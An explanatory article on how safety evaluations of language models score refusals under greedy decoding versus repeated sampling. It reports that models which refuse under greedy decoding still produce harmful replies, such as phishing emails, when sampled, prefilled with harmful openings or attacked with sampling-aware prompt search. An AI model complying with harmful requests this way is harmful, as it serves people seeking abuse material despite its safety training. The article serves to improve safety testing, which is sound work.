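# Greedy decoding, repeated sampling and worst-of-K tests in language-model safety evaluation

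## What are greedy and sampled decoding, and what does a safety test record?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A separate procedure, the decoding method, uses those probabilities to produce the text a user reads. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. Sampling draws each piece at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

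The difference matters for safety evaluation, where testers send a model harmful requests and check whether it refuses. Many of these tests use only the greedy reply to each request, but people who use chat products mostly get sampled replies. A test can therefore record a refusal for a request that the same model would sometimes fulfil. Other tests sample several replies (K) to each request and score the worst one.

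### From probabilities to text

Models work in tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything generated so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With a temperature setting T it reads

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

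At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Any other T raises each of those to the power 1/T and rescales them so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0.1 the first token has about 0.999. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches 0, where the token with the highest logit has all the probability.

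Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling (or nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold. In the example above, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with a threshold of 0.8 both keep the first two tokens, whose probabilities rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. The methods differ when the model is confident. If one token has probability 0.95, top-p at 0.8 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 2 still keeps a second. In a safety test, if truncation removes the first token of a harmful reply, that reply can't occur, however often the tester samples.

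Greedy decoding follows one path to a reply, while sampling can follow many. Lin and colleagues count 10²⁰ possible replies of only 20 tokens when ten tokens are available at each step.

The greedy reply is not always the model's most probable reply. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the model divides its probability among three endings, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After B, it puts 0.9 on one ending. Greedy decoding picks A and then the most probable ending after A, which gives a reply with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The most probable reply through B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it compares single tokens rather than whole replies.

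The probabilities are much smaller for replies of ordinary length. If each of 200 greedy tokens has probability 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of less than one in a billion, so sampling would almost never reproduce it word for word. We can't tell from the greedy reply alone whether sampled replies would at least be of the same kind, such as refusals when the greedy reply is a refusal.

### From a harmful request to a success rate

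Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out the testing procedure in a form that is still typical. Their benchmark holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only, in areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. For each behaviour a tester supplies one or more prompts that try to elicit it. The model under test generates a completion, that is, one full reply, to each prompt. A judge then marks the completion 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Take a request for a phishing email: a completion that declines gets 0, and one that contains a usable email gets 1. The attack success rate is the average of the marks,

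$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $x_i$ is one of N prompts, $f(x_i)$ the completion, y the behaviour and c the judge's mark.

The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and the test records only a yes or no for each completion. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used classifiers, and checked them on difficult cases such as completions that begin with a refusal but then carry out the request. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o judge each completion under three differently worded instructions, and three of the authors settled the cases where its labels disagreed.

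The formula also hides an assumption. It treats $f(x_i)$ as one definite text, which is legitimate because Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding, under which the same prompt should always give the same completion. Once the model samples, the completion is random and so is the mark. What stays constant from one draw to the next is a probability:

$$p_i = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x_i)\, J(x_i, r)$$

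Here r runs over all possible completions, $P(r \mid x_i)$ is the chance of drawing r, and J is 1 if the judge calls r harmful and 0 otherwise. We call $p_i$ the failure probability of prompt i, the chance that one sampled completion to it is harmful. (It is unrelated to the p in "top-p".) It depends on both the prompt and the settings, so changing the temperature, truncation rule, system prompt or maximum length can change $p_i$ for the same model and request.

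A test might report any of three easily confused results. The greedy verdict is the judge's mark on the one greedy completion. The single-sample failure rate is the average of p over the prompts in the test set, or roughly the share of harmful requests that would succeed if somebody made each of them once. A worst-of-K test draws K completions per prompt and scores the most harmful one. With a yes-or-no judge, a prompt fails if any of its K completions fails, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^K if the draws are independent. The share of prompts that fail this way is the attack success rate at K, or ASR@K.

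Here are the three on an invented test set of five prompts, with K = 10.

| Prompt | Greedy verdict | Failure probability p | Chance of at least one harmful completion in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | 0 | 0% |
| B | refusal | 0.01 | 10% |
| C | refusal | 0.05 | 40% |
| D | refusal | 0.10 | 65% |
| E | harmful | 0.70 | over 99.9% |
| Whole set | 20% harmful | 17% on average | 43% on average |

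The greedy rate is only slightly higher than the single-sample rate here, but comparing only these two figures hides a difference between prompts that sampling can reveal. Greedy decoding gives the same mark to prompt A, which never fails, and prompt D, which fails one time in ten.

The greedy verdict can also differ from p rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose a model begins a harmful reply with probability 0.4 and each of two differently worded refusals with probability 0.3, and the first token determines which reply follows. The greedy verdict is "harmful", although the model refuses 60% of the time.

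Some tests draw one sampled completion per prompt. Over a large test set, this gives a fair estimate of the single-sample failure rate. The result is very weak evidence about any particular prompt, because a prompt with p = 0.10 will pass nine times out of ten.

### Why testers settled on temperature 0

Mazeika and colleagues say they used greedy decoding for efficiency, and they cite earlier papers on attacks that did the same. They compared 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. Testing every attack against every model and defence on all 400 text behaviours would take 237,600 completions at one per combination, and each completion would need to be judged. Sampling ten completions per prompt would raise the total to nearly 2.4 million.

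Greedy decoding is also more repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, using five random seeds (the numbers that start off a random generator), and measured how often a single run matched the verdict from all five. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Even three runs at temperature 1.0 matched only 94.8% of the time. A tester who can do only one run therefore gets a steadier answer from greedy decoding, though the 1.3% of mismatches at temperature 0 suggests that it isn't perfectly repeatable.

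But these figures show only that results are steady across runs at the same temperature. A model that always refused under greedy decoding but often didn't refuse when sampled would score just as well at temperature 0.

Greedy decoding also makes results easier to compare, because two laboratories that both use it don't have to agree on a temperature, a truncation rule or a number of draws. Mazeika and colleagues made a similar argument about the number of tokens a model may generate, which earlier papers had not standardized. They found that this number could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512 for everyone. Applying the argument to greedy decoding extends it, since the only benefit of greedy decoding they mention is efficiency.

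Greedy decoding is also used outside safety work. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether tree-structured expressions survive a round trip through a language model, and uses temperature 0 in all its main experiments. On the model Phi-4, accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0 and 13.9% at temperature 1.0. The paper's reasons for using temperature 0 are that it gives the highest accuracy and removes the variation between seeds. Those reasons are reasonable for a test of ability, which is usually meant to show what a model can do under good conditions. They do not carry over to a safety test, because the conditions that make a model look its best are the ones most likely to hide a failure.

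Safety researchers still commonly use greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues, who tested 14 models on harmful multiple-choice questions, set the temperature to 0 wherever they could to reduce sampling variance. Lin and colleagues object that most tests of this kind use only greedy decoding and so neglect the rest of the output distribution. *Position* (2025) argues that safety evaluations lack robustness and lists the exclusive use of greedy decoding among the field's faults. More broadly, it objects that evaluation protocols differ from paper to paper, which introduces bias and measurement noise and makes earlier results laborious to reproduce.

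### Can a tester still set the temperature?

Testers can run a model with public weights on their own machines and use any decoding method. For a closed model, they are limited to the settings in the provider's interface, which for several recent models no longer include a choice of decoding method.

Anthropic's *Method* page for the temperature parameter in its Ruby library gives a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1.0, and says that even 0 does not make the results fully deterministic. Anthropic has since restricted this setting on several models, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. On Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default returns an error. These parameters can also trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. In August 2026 the company removed all three from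 the methods that send messages in its Python library. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts them, since a November 2026 note explains what a non-default temperature may do to the watermark in that model's text. The evidence for Claude Fable 5.1 is second-hand and comes from LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to many providers' models and reports the same error for a non-default temperature or top-p.

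OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort for the company's current flagship, from low to max. These levels control how much the model reasons before it answers and do not replace a temperature setting. According to LiteLLM, OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature, so users should leave it unset. GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model lower in OpenAI's range, may be an exception. It still offers reasoning effort "none", the only level at which OpenAI accepted a temperature on the earlier GPT-5.4. A tester would have to check whether Terra accepts a temperature of 0 at that level.

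An outside tester can't run a greedy test on the Claude models that reject all three sampling parameters. Setting top-k to 1 would have the same effect as setting temperature to 0, but these models reject both settings with an error. The tester can only sample at the provider's default settings.

This creates a problem for any study that uses "temperature 0 where possible" across a mixed group of models, because it may be comparing greedy verdicts on some models with single random draws on others. Chen and colleagues faced a version of this problem when an interface exposed no temperature control. They kept the default, which they describe as deterministic or low in randomness. That looks optimistic as a general assumption about defaults. The default on Anthropic's documented scale is 1.0, the top of the range, and a refusal at that setting is a single draw from a distribution whose p could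 be zero or one in ten.

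## Why can a model refuse under greedy decoding and still produce harm when sampled?

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, however small its lead. The greedy reply is therefore a refusal whether the token that starts the refusal has probability 0.51 or 0.999. Sampling picks a different first token on about half of all draws when that probability is 0.51, but on only one draw in a thousand when it is 0.999.

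Suppose a model responding to a harmful request has two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal, with probability 0.9, and one that begins a compliant reply, with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the first token determines whether the whole reply refuses or complies. Under greedy decoding the model refuses every time, because the refusal token is more probable. At T = 1 each sampled reply has a 10% chance of complying, so the chance that at least one of 20 independent samples complies is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

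A lower temperature makes the refusing token more probable relative to the complying one. The ratio is 9 to 1 at T = 1 and 81 to 1 (9²) at T = 0.5. At T = 0.5, the complying token has a probability of 1/82, or 1.2%, and a set of 20 samples has a 22% chance of containing a complying reply. At T = 0, no reply complies, however many the tester requests. The same is true at T = 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.9, because that threshold keeps only the refusing token.

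Greedy decoding can also produce a refusal when most sampled replies comply, the reverse of the earlier example in which the model mostly refused. Suppose a model has one refusing opening with probability 0.4 and six differently worded complying openings with probability 0.1 each. Greedy decoding refuses because the refusal is the most likely single opening, but at T = 1 the model complies 60% of the time. At temperature T, the odds of refusing against complying are 4^(1/T) to 6, so the model mostly refuses below a temperature of about 0.77 and mostly complies above it.

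| Temperature | Refusal 0.9, compliance 0.1: one draw complies | At least one of 20 complies | Refusal 0.4, six complying openings at 0.1: one draw complies | At least one of 20 complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 22% | 27% | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 57% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 88% | 60% | over 99.9% |

A model can plausibly refuse under greedy decoding and still comply when sampled because refusals have fewer common openings than helpful answers do. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. A phishing email could open with a subject line, a greeting or a remark to the user, so the probability of writing one is divided among those openings.

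In many real cases, the share of replies that comply is probably much smaller than in either example. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful greedy replies to 1.6% of requests, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

When two possible next words are almost equally likely, even the greedy reply can change from run to run. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and on a shared server that order can depend on which other users' requests the machine is handling. These errors can put "butter" first, which then changes the rest of the text. If the near tie were between refusing and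 complying, the result of a greedy test on that prompt would be close to arbitrary.

### Why the first tokens matter so much

Both examples assume that the opening settles the rest of the reply. Without that assumption the failure probability has two parts:

$$p = q\,h_{\text{comply}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{refuse}}$$

Here q is the chance that a reply opens by complying, $h_{\text{comply}}$ is the chance that such a reply turns out harmful, and $h_{\text{refuse}}$ is the chance that a reply that opens with a refusal turns out harmful.

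Qi and colleagues ran experiments that come close to measuring both h terms. They started the reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat hardly ever produced harm on these requests otherwise, but it did so 42.1% of the time after 5 such tokens and 57.0% after 40. They also started the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests with no fixed opening and to 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A model learns from ordinary writing that text that starts by declining usually goes on declining.

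Qi and colleagues call the underlying problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. As direct evidence, they compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token along harmful answers. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

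The probability of a particular harmful reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If the second factor stays near 1, the model looks safe until sampling produces that first token, and then the rest of the harmful reply almost certainly follows.

Qi and colleagues also explain why training would stop there. Models first learn refusals from written examples, and people don't naturally write replies that start giving harmful instructions and then break off. Later, reinforcement learning grades replies that the model generated. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the model gets almost no penalty for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

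If a refusing opening never leads to harm, multiplying the example's 0.1 chance of complying by 42.1% gives a p of about 0.042. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 then falls from 88% to 58%. This is only a rough guide, because Qi and colleagues took their openings from harmful answers that another model had written.

The best evidence that shallow safety training causes failures under sampling is that deeper training reduces them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, paired with replies that often begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before refusing. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. When they sampled with varied temperatures and truncation settings, the attack success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on their own benchmark and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The model's win rate in a test of general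 helpfulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Researchers were still reporting the same weakness in 2026, three years after Llama-2's release. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Across three models, the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. How far into a reply the protection extends therefore depends on the training method, and the standard method still leaves later tokens much less protected.

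*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models keep some information about whether a reply is harmful even when they continue it. The experimenters interrupted replies partway through with the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text, more clearly the longer the reply had run. The state at the generated words distinguished them much less clearly. A late refusal therefore seems possible in principle, even though ordinary generation often doesn't produce one.

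Speculative decoding, like random sampling, can change the opening of a reply. It speeds up generation by accepting several tokens in one step, and Google uses it in its AI Overviews. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small deviations caused by speculative decoding early in a reply can turn a refusal into compliance under attack, and that tests of general usefulness don't reveal the change. The paper's remedy, which takes account of token position, cuts attack success rates by up to 92.4%.

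Another remedy, used in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, is to start the reply with a refusal. A detector flags unsafe prompts, and the software writes one or two refusal tokens before the model takes over. The first token is then safe at any temperature, but only for prompts the detector catches. Results from Qi and colleagues give this approach some support, since their safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models produced no harmful output when their replies began with a fixed refusal.

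### Branches later in a reply

A reply that opens with a refusal can still become harmful later. Lin and colleagues, who search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones, don't discard those that open with a refusal, because models often refuse and then comply. This may not conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding of no harm after refusing openings, since Lin and colleagues deliberately look for improbable continuations that a test with a few ordinary draws would rarely reach.

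The number of possible paths grows quickly with length, even when truncation removes most tokens. In Lin and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, truncation left an average of about 2.33 tokens to choose from at each step, and refusals ran to about 23 tokens. That gives roughly 2.33²³, or 280 million, possible paths over the length of one refusal. The 70B version had about 1.77 choices per step and 12-token refusals, which gives fewer than a thousand. These figures are rough because they come from raising an average to a power. Most of the paths are presumably other refusals.

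The risk of sampling a harmful reply also grows with the reply's length. Suppose that at each of n points in a reply the model has a small chance ε of moving onto a harmful path, and that it never returns. Greedy decoding takes the safe token every time, while a sampled reply fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is 2% over 20 points and 39% over 500. If the model recovers from half of its departures, the 39% falls to 22%. A long answer to a borderline request therefore gives the model many more chances to fail than a short refusal does.

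Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, shows how one sampled token can lead to the rest of an answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that greedy decoding consistently suppressed. Once sampling produced its first token, "1", the model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens that followed, such as "3" and "years".

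Another of their examples is harder to interpret. The question is which bus route will replace route 666, and the answer is 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy replies, one of them a prayer, but each produced 669 at least once in 64 samples at a temperature of only 0.2. A comparison model labelled "Retrain" did too. In this field that label normally means a model trained without the passage in question, so 669 may be a good guess, and a single correct answer among many samples doesn't prove that the knowledge survived.

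When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning is another source of variation, because it can contain hundreds of sampled tokens. Suppose 80% of a model's reasoning chains end with the request classed as forbidden, and 1% of the answers that follow are harmful. The other 20% end with the request classed as legitimate, and half of the answers that follow are harmful. A sampled answer is therefore harmful with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%. Greedy decoding produces only one chain, probably of the more common kind, and the answer after it will probably be a refusal.

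The evidence for this in safety tests is less direct than the evidence about openings. Joshi and colleagues report that restricting a model to one deterministic chain lowers its accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that sampling several chains and comparing their answers works better. If different chains reach different answers to a mathematics problem, they may well reach different decisions about a request. Joshi and colleagues also report dangerous replies that deterministic runs missed, but they varied the prompts as well as sampling, so these replies can't be attributed to sampling alone.

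### When probability moves but the top token stays the same

Further training can change a model's token probabilities without changing which token ranks first, and this seems to have happened with a defence called Booster.

Booster addresses harmful fine-tuning. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo its refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after just six updates, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

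Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, try to prepare the model in advance by minimizing

$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}\right)\right)$$

where w stands for the model's weights, f for its loss on examples of safe replies and h for its loss on harmful answers. A lower h means that the model gives those answers more probability. The term in brackets is the amount by which one simulated training step of size α on harmful data would reduce h, and λ sets how heavily this counts. The aim is a model that learns slowly from harmful data.

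Booster worked by the measure Huang and colleagues used. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and then ran a classifier on its replies to 1,000 harmful instructions. The classifier marked 8.3% of the replies as unsafe with Booster and 33.7% with standard safety training.

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (ICML 2026) reports that a model defended with Booster looks safe under greedy decoding after the attack, but its safety breaks down when it is sampled. According to the abstract, probability shifts from refusing tokens to complying ones while the top token stays the same, which the paper calls "compliant leakage". In an invented example, a refusing token's probability might fall from 98% to 55% while a complying token's rises from 2% to 45%. Greedy decoding would still choose the refusing token, but a single sampled draw would have a 45% chance of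 choosing the complying one.

According to the abstract, the failure is partly due to the design of the penalty, which is applied to single steps and single tokens. Fine-tuning in the experiment above makes 2,000 real updates (20 passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 10), while each update of Booster's own training simulates one step. Shifts too small to matter in one step can add up over 2,000. The paper therefore proposes penalizing the leakage during fine-tuning, along the whole sequence of updates, and reports consistently less harm under sampling.

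The original Booster results fit this account. In Huang and colleagues' plots, the share of unsafe replies stayed low during fine-tuning while the loss on harmful answers slowly fell, which means those answers were becoming more probable. The loss covers whole answers, so it can't confirm that the change happened at the first tokens, where the later paper locates it.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested Booster with sampled replies. The defended model refused every harmful prompt before the attack and half of them afterwards. The defence therefore fails often under sampling, but there was no greedy run on the same model, so we can't tell how many of these failures greedy decoding would have missed. The figures also vary between training runs. Retraining a combination of Booster and another defence under identical settings changed its refusal rate after the attack from 20% to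 40%.

### Choosing a defence on greedy results

Greedy verdicts change only when the top token changes, so a developer who tunes a defence on them won't see a refusal's probability fall from 0.99 to 0.51. This matters because such defences can be very sensitive to their settings. Raising Booster's λ from 20 to 100, for example, increased the share of unsafe replies from 5.2% to 77.2%. A developer who picks λ by greedy score can't distinguish a setting that barely keeps refusals on top from one that makes them nearly certain.

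Testing only with greedy decoding can also lead to the wrong choice between defences. For example, defence A might give the refusing token a probability of 0.55 on all of 100 harmful prompts, while defence B gives it 0.99 on 97 of them and 0.10 on the other three. If a complying token always leads to harm, A fails on 0% of prompts under greedy decoding and B on 3%, so A looks safer. With one sample per prompt at T = 1, A fails 45% of the time and B less than 4%.

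Ordinary safety training may have a related problem, overfitting to the model's default sampling settings. For 30 of 128 prompts, Lin and colleagues found no harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B under its default settings but found one under others, which they take as support for this idea. However, truncation alone could produce the same pattern. In the example where refusal has probability 0.9, the model's default top-p threshold of 0.9 removes the complying token and top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps it, whatever settings the developers used in training. Lin and colleagues also stopped searching after ten minutes per prompt, so they could have missed harmful replies under the default settings.

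Some defences still work when the decoding changes. Lin and colleagues tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations and train it to behave safely anyway. They found harmful replies for none of the 128 prompts under default decoding and for only three (2.34%) under top-k sampling with k = 5.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that greedy tests falsely indicated success in both unlearning and safety training. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues compared unlearning methods on three benchmarks, the ranking under greedy decoding mostly held across changes in temperature, truncation and number of samples. In that comparison, a greedy test would usually have picked the better method but greatly understated how much it leaked.

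A developer can also train against sampled replies. Scholten and colleagues add a term to the training objective that controls how widely the model spreads its probability. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this makes the model more deterministic, when good unlearning should keep its replies varied and remove only the sensitive ones. Their method samples several replies to each question during training, picks the ones that leak most, and adds them to the material the model must unlearn. On one benchmark this brought leakage close to zero even with 128 samples per question, and on another it beat earlier methods at most sample counts.

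## How large is the gap in models that have been measured?

Angell and colleagues measured gaps of 18 to 83 percentage points between one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled replies to plain harmful requests. They sent 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five open models without any jailbreak (extra wording that gets round a refusal). One request was for instructions on writing a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Each model gave one greedy reply to each request and then 10,000 replies at T = 1. A classifier built for the benchmark scored every reply on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

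| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 |

The models differ much more under repeated sampling than under greedy decoding. Olmo-3-7B's greedy score of 0.3% is one request out of 313 and Llama-3.1-8B's 1.6% is five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 10,000 samples, the counts are about 56 and 232, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two models are almost the same size, so the difference probably comes from their training.

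The ranking can also depend on how many samples the tester draws per request. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more of them after 1,000 samples per request, including at 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 would probably have judged Llama safer.

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge could produce a large gap by mistake. If it wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one "harmful" reply from that error alone. Olmo's result roughly limits how high the error rate could be. If the judge made such mistakes equally often on every model, the rate can't be much above one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have pushed Olmo's result above 17.9%. Judge errors could then explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 points. This argument is weakest in assuming equal error rates, since *Position*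 reports that common judges are biased for or against particular models.

### Is it the randomness or the number of tries?

The greedy column reports one try with no randomness, while the other column reports 10,000 random draws. To separate the effect of randomness from the effect of more tries, we would need the single-sample failure rate at T = 1, which the table doesn't include.

The totals barely constrain the single-sample failure rate. If each of the 232 requests that Llama-3.1-8B failed on had produced one harmful reply in 10,000, the rate would be about 0.007%, far below the greedy rate of 1.6%. If each had produced harm on half of its draws, the rate would be 37%. The true rates must vary across requests, but the evidence suggests that many are near the low end. Angell and colleagues say that for some requests harm appears only after 10,000 samples or more. The change in ranking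 after 1,000 samples also means that some requests were still failing for the first time then.

The large increase also needs randomness and repetition together, so we can't divide the 72 points between them. Repeating a greedy run adds almost nothing, because the model gives nearly the same reply each time. Drawing a single random reply might also add very little if most failure probabilities are tiny.

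*The Instability of Safety* comes closer to isolating randomness, because it varies the temperature while keeping the number of draws fixed. Its October 2026 version tests four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks, 491 from the AdvBench benchmark and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered each request five times, with different random seeds, at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if its replies don't all get the same label.

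| Model | Flips at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Flips over all 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Raising the temperature from T = 0 to T = 1.0, with five replies at each setting, increases the average flip rate by about 12 points, from 7.8% to 19.4%. Much of the increase comes at low temperatures, so even a little randomness can make a model's verdicts much less steady. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate, for example, rises by more than five points between T = 0 and T = 0.3 and hardly at all after that.

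The flips at T = 0 have two causes. First, rounding errors can change a greedy reply from run to run. All five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Second, the judge ran at its default temperature and sometimes labelled identical replies differently. This happened for 9 of the 154 requests on which Qwen's five replies were identical, and for 1 of the 643 on which Llama's were.

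More flips did not mean more harm on average. The share of replies that fully complied was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%, compared with about 6% across all four temperatures, calculated from the rates for the individual models. *The Instability of Safety* suggests that replies at high temperature may be too incoherent to engage with the request, in which case the low figure isn't a sign of better safety. Even so, a single random draw at that temperature was no more likely to comply than a greedy reply. Randomness seems to have made failures in these models less predictable rather than more common, and it took repeated draws to find them.

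Over all 20 replies, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%) produced full compliance at least once. Among those 454, the median expected number of tries to get a compliant reply was two, and 69% had an expected number of five or fewer. These numbers are much lower than the thousands of samples in Angell and colleagues' experiment, but they exclude every combination that produced no compliant reply in 20 tries, and 20 tries will nearly always miss compliance that occurs once in a thousand. Both results can hold for the same model if it complies with a few requests every second or third time and with many more very rarely.

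### What kinds of requests flip?

The overall flip rate averages 24.9% over the four models, but many of these flips are between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer rather than between refusal and harm. *The Instability of Safety* repeats the calculation with only two labels, and the average falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate is 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. Both judges labelled the replies of two models, and keeping only the replies on which they agreed lowers the flip rate for those models from 26.8% to 17.5%. We can't attribute the whole drop to judge error, because the replies that judges disagree about are often borderline.

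Copyright requests are by far the least stable. The paper calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% are unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking, 20% of 30 about misinformation and none of 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests also received full compliance 45.9% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm, while training gives it clear guidance on self-harm.

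This concentration may be even stronger than the paper suggests. Across all 876 requests, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied in 5.9% of its replies. If the category figures are for the same model, as the wording implies, copyright requests account for nearly all of that compliance, since 45.9% of the 112 copyright requests and 5.9% of all 876 requests both come to about 51. The categories are rough because they come from keyword matching, but a developer mainly worried about weapons or cyberattacks shouldn't assume that a quarter of those requests would flip.

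However, copyright can't explain the whole gap. The requests Angell and colleagues quote are about phishing, spreading xenophobia and making somebody feel inferior because of their gender, and repeated sampling produced harmful replies to many requests in the same set.

### What happens under attack?

The gap is also large when the prompts are adversarial. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) took the first 100 requests in HarmBench and applied five automated methods that search for wording more likely to make a model comply. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had already elicited harmful replies in 2023 by changing the decoding settings, but Beyer and colleagues combined repeated sampling with the search for prompts. Here are the success rates after 250 steps of the most effective search method.

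| Model | Success with one reply | Success with 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |

Beyer and colleagues' baseline is the usual protocol, which scores one greedy reply. If the first column follows that protocol, this comparison also mixes the effect of randomness with the effect of repetition. But the gap is as large as 67 points with far fewer tries than in Angell and colleagues' experiment.

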